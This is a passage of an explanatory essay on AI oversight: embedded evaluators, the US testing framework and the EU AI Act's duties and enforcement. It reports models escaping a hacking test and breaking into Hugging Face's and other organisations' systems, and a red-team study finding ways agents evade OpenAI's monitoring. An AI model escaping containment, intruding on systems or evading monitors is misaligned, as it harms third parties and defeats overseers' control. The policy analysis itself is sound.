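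In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a public authority that can order the bank to change.

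OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. When models are replaced quickly, a delay shortens the time that findings are current. If an assessor finishes a report one month after a model's release, waits two more months to publish at OpenAI's request, and the next model arrives a month later, the public has current findings for only one month.

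Giving outside researchers access can uncover problems. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways for an agent to avoid detection. It also reports that when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

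Nobody could have learned this from a published framework, but the companies chose their assessors, agreed the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful when factories lost the power to choose and pay them. The AI assessors may be more candid than those auditors because they have reputations to protect and can publish criticism. However, a developer that expects an embarrassing report can still decide not to invite any assessors.

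### The federal testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not require developers to get a license. Thirty days may be enough to test a model's hacking skills, but Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk took longer than the time between model releases.

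The government soon also used compulsion. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, within days of the company publicly releasing one of them, Fable 5. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

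A developer that refuses "voluntary" testing must now consider whether officials will block its model by other means. This gives the scheme more force than the White House commitments of 2023 had, but it still has no published standard. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November, so neither the public nor competing developers can check whether officials apply the same test to every company.

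## The EU AI Act: legal duties with an optional code of practice

The European Union, unlike the US federal government, has published the rules by which it judges AI developers. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer *general-purpose AI models* in the EU, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Developers can show how they meet these duties by signing a code of practice or in some other way. As in Australian privacy law since 2014, the statute binds them whether or not they sign.

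### Duties for every developer, and more for the most advanced

Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners who have reserved their rights;
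- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the material it used for training.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose *systemic risk*, which means a risk of large-scale harm from models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. Developers must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers it runs on, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

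"Mitigate" is as open to interpretation as "necessary" is in data protection law. A developer that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2% has mitigated the risk, but Article 55 sets no figure for how low the risk must be.

### What a signature changes

The code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter sets out practical measures for meeting the copyright duty. Both are for every developer, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models.

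A company can then take one of two routes:

1. If it signs, it follows the code and cites this as evidence that it complies with the Act.
2. If it doesn't sign, it devises its own methods and has to satisfy the Commission that they are adequate.

On either route, the Commission can still find that the company has broken the Act. Article 53 grants a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes a company complies, only to companies that follow a European harmonised standard. It treats the code as a stopgap until one appears. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes compliance with the code as creating the same presumption, but Article 53 does not extend it to signatories.

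The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. They assessed the code's text rather than companies' conduct, so a company could sign the code and still skip tests that it requires.

Signing the code has practical advantages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and must give more detailed answers. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

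Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies signed the code at the start. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI had complained that the copyright rules were overreach, and it must show by other means that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

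Meta signed no part of the final code, arguing in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta therefore does not have to follow the code's particular procedures, but Articles 53 and 55 apply to it as much as to OpenAI.

### From "mitigate" to a threshold

The code is much more specific than the statute about what developers must do, but it is less specific about how safe the result must be. The risk that a model will help someone hack computer systems shows where the developer has discretion. The table follows Gardhouse and colleagues' account of the code.

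| Stage | What it requires on hacking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU legislators |
| The code's list of risks | Always assess "cyber offence", along with three other specified risks | The experts who wrote the code |
| The code's rules on testing | Test the model in ways that bring out its full abilities, including with tools attached | The experts set the aim; the developer chooses the tests |
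| The code's rules on acceptable risk | Define risk levels linked to the model's abilities, and leave a safety margin | The experts require levels; **the developer sets them** |
| The developer's framework | Describe the levels and the safeguards for each | The developer |
| Release | Hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable | The developer, though the Commission can intervene |

(The other three specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for further systemic risks themselves.)

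OpenAI itself, for example, defined the "critical" level of hacking ability that GPT-6 Astra reached, chose the safeguards, and judged them sufficient for release.

Suppose two developers use the same set of 100 simulated attacks. The first considers the risk unacceptable if a model succeeds in 60 and leaves a margin of ten, so it holds back any model that succeeds in 50 or more. The second sets its limit at 80 with a margin of five, so it holds back any model that succeeds in 75 or more. If a model succeeded in 65 attacks, the first company would have to improve its safeguards before selling it, but the second could sell it as it is. Both could be following the code, provided each had justified its criteria.

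The code limits this discretion in one respect. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises that signatories will often have to "adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one company develops a much better test for hacking ability, its competitors would need a good reason to keep using a worse one. Because this requirement is about methods, it would push the two developers towards the same test but not the same pass mark.

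Elsewhere the code lists types of safeguard without making them compulsory. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of tools for identifying AI agents and monitoring incidents, which a developer adopts only if it considers them appropriate. They argue that this flexibility helps the code keep up with the technology but invites different interpretations and makes enforcement harder.

METR (2025) has published a template that developers can use to turn the code into their own framework. It marks which passages derive from the code or the Act, and covers topics such as test quality, incident readiness and a change log. METR had to explain how it interpreted some of the code's requirements, so even a careful signatory will still have to interpret parts of it.

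*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that signatories must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. They must also send a report on each systemic-risk model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they act in good faith. The AI Office may therefore first read about a model's risks three weeks after the public starts using it. The voluntary American scheme can give officials access before release.

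But the Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's threshold. If it thought the second company's limit of 75 attacks was too high, it could require stricter safeguards, even though the company had followed its own framework. California can't do this under SB 53. To use this power well, the AI Office needs its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and staff who can defend it against the developer's engineers.

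### Three powers and a small staff

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained three powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence. It can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. It can then require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

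A developer can try to avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The developer could then write the details of its own remedy, but the Commission would first have to identify a serious risk and would later have to agree that the remedy was adequate.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a company that gives misleading information can also be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. If skipping a precaution saved Alphabet €10 million, even a 1% chance of that fine would cost it an expected €90 million. SB 53's much smaller fines are a far weaker deterrent.

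The Commission may rarely impose the maximum fine, though, and it must first show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. That requirement could be an obstacle, as it was in the Luxembourg regulator's case against Amazon.

Staffing is a more immediate constraint. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, against a goal of 140. They worked across six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. Slow recruitment, uncompetitive pay and pressure to balance nationalities had made it hard to fill posts. In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to AP. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

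The AI Office has one advantage over the authorities that enforce the GDPR. It alone supervises every general-purpose model, so a developer can't choose a lenient regulator by moving its headquarters to another member state. But an understaffed or timid AI Office would weaken supervision throughout the EU.

Outsiders can supply some of the information that a small staff would miss. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out how companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain if they think its developer has broken the Act. These companies may notice faults that the AI Office would not, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. The Act gives citizens no right to sue for a breach, though they may have a claim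 under other EU laws.

### The first requests for information

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid of sanctions.

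The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after receiving them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which concerned model security, independent evaluation, and how developers monitor models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

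The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. These companies must supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

A missing summary is easy to detect, like a missing reject button on a cookie banner. More than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began, which suggests that the duty alone achieved little with companies that had stayed out of the talks. Some may not have been late, however, because the rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

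A request is also not a finding that a company has broken the law. The requests show that the AI Office was willing to act quickly on an obvious omission. It is much harder to tell whether the office can recognise a poor test of a model's hacking abilities, and the answers to the first set of requests are not public.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Office's first major case concerns accidents during safety tests. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an isolated hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests in which a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

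Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission asked the companies for more information. It wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. By 24 November it had sent each company two requests and received their replies.

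The main legal dispute is whether the Act applied to these models. It exempts some research and development before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers models in testing. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

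This answer covers the harm but creates a timing problem. A developer needs to assess the risk of escape before it runs the test. If the duty to do so begins only when the model escapes, a developer that skips the assessment breaks no duty. The Commission could reply that the duty continues after the escape, but then it could punish only a slow or inadequate response.

The Commission has a better argument if the developer was also using the model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a model that a company builds into its own system counts as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses such a model internally may therefore owe all the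 duties in Article 55. This argument might still fail if the developer had only tested the model, because testing a model is not obviously the same as using it. The exemption would be much less help for a model that was already on sale in the EU.

The code covers more of a model's development than the Act does on the narrow reading. Its safety chapter treats evaluation as necessary throughout "the entire model lifecycle", and signatories commit to deciding whether a model is safe enough to continue developing. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta has not. If the narrow reading is right, signatories have promised more than the Act requires.

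The Commission could not fine them simply for breaking that promise. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act, failing to provide information or access to a model, and disobeying an order, but it does not list breaches of the code. A broken promise might still be evidence of negligence, because it would show the company knew what precautions to take. Anthropic's case could depend partly on whether it was negligent, because KultureGeek attributes the faulty connection to Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular. The Commission would have to decide how closely a developer must check a contractor's work.

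OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so they could also argue that it can't fine them for what happened before then. The Commission could reply that the companies' duties had already applied for a year and that it gave them that time to comply.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no penalty over the incidents. Bloomberg added that formal investigations could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission also conducts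 the EU's trade policy, so it has more reason than an independent regulator to consider how Washington will react.

### Signatories and the companies that refused

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies facing possible investigation, both signed the code, so signing has not protected them from scrutiny. This doesn't mean that signatories are less careful, since both companies run some of the most demanding tests on some of the most capable models and disclosed the incidents themselves. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control over agents at Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the code, and at Meta, which did not sign.

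Signatories don't always publish more thorough safety frameworks than other companies either. Meta refused to sign but has published a detailed framework. When xAI signed the safety chapter, its framework did not tie releases to the thresholds it set. Mistral signed all three chapters but had published no framework by June 2026. It may have sent one to the AI Office privately, or it may have no model that counts as a systemic risk.

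The AI Office could resolve some of these uncertainties, because it receives signatories' frameworks and model reports and can demand equivalent documents from Meta. Outsiders can't compare these documents because they can't read them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that published frameworks were still vague five months after the code, though the code may have improved the versions companies send to the AI Office.

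The missing summaries of training data also cannot show whether the code works. Every developer must publish a summary using the AI Office's template, whether or not it has signed the code, and the Commission has not named the companies it contacted in August. If it published their names and answers, researchers could at least check how many had signed the code, how many had offered only older models, and how many had ignored a duty that plainly applied to them.
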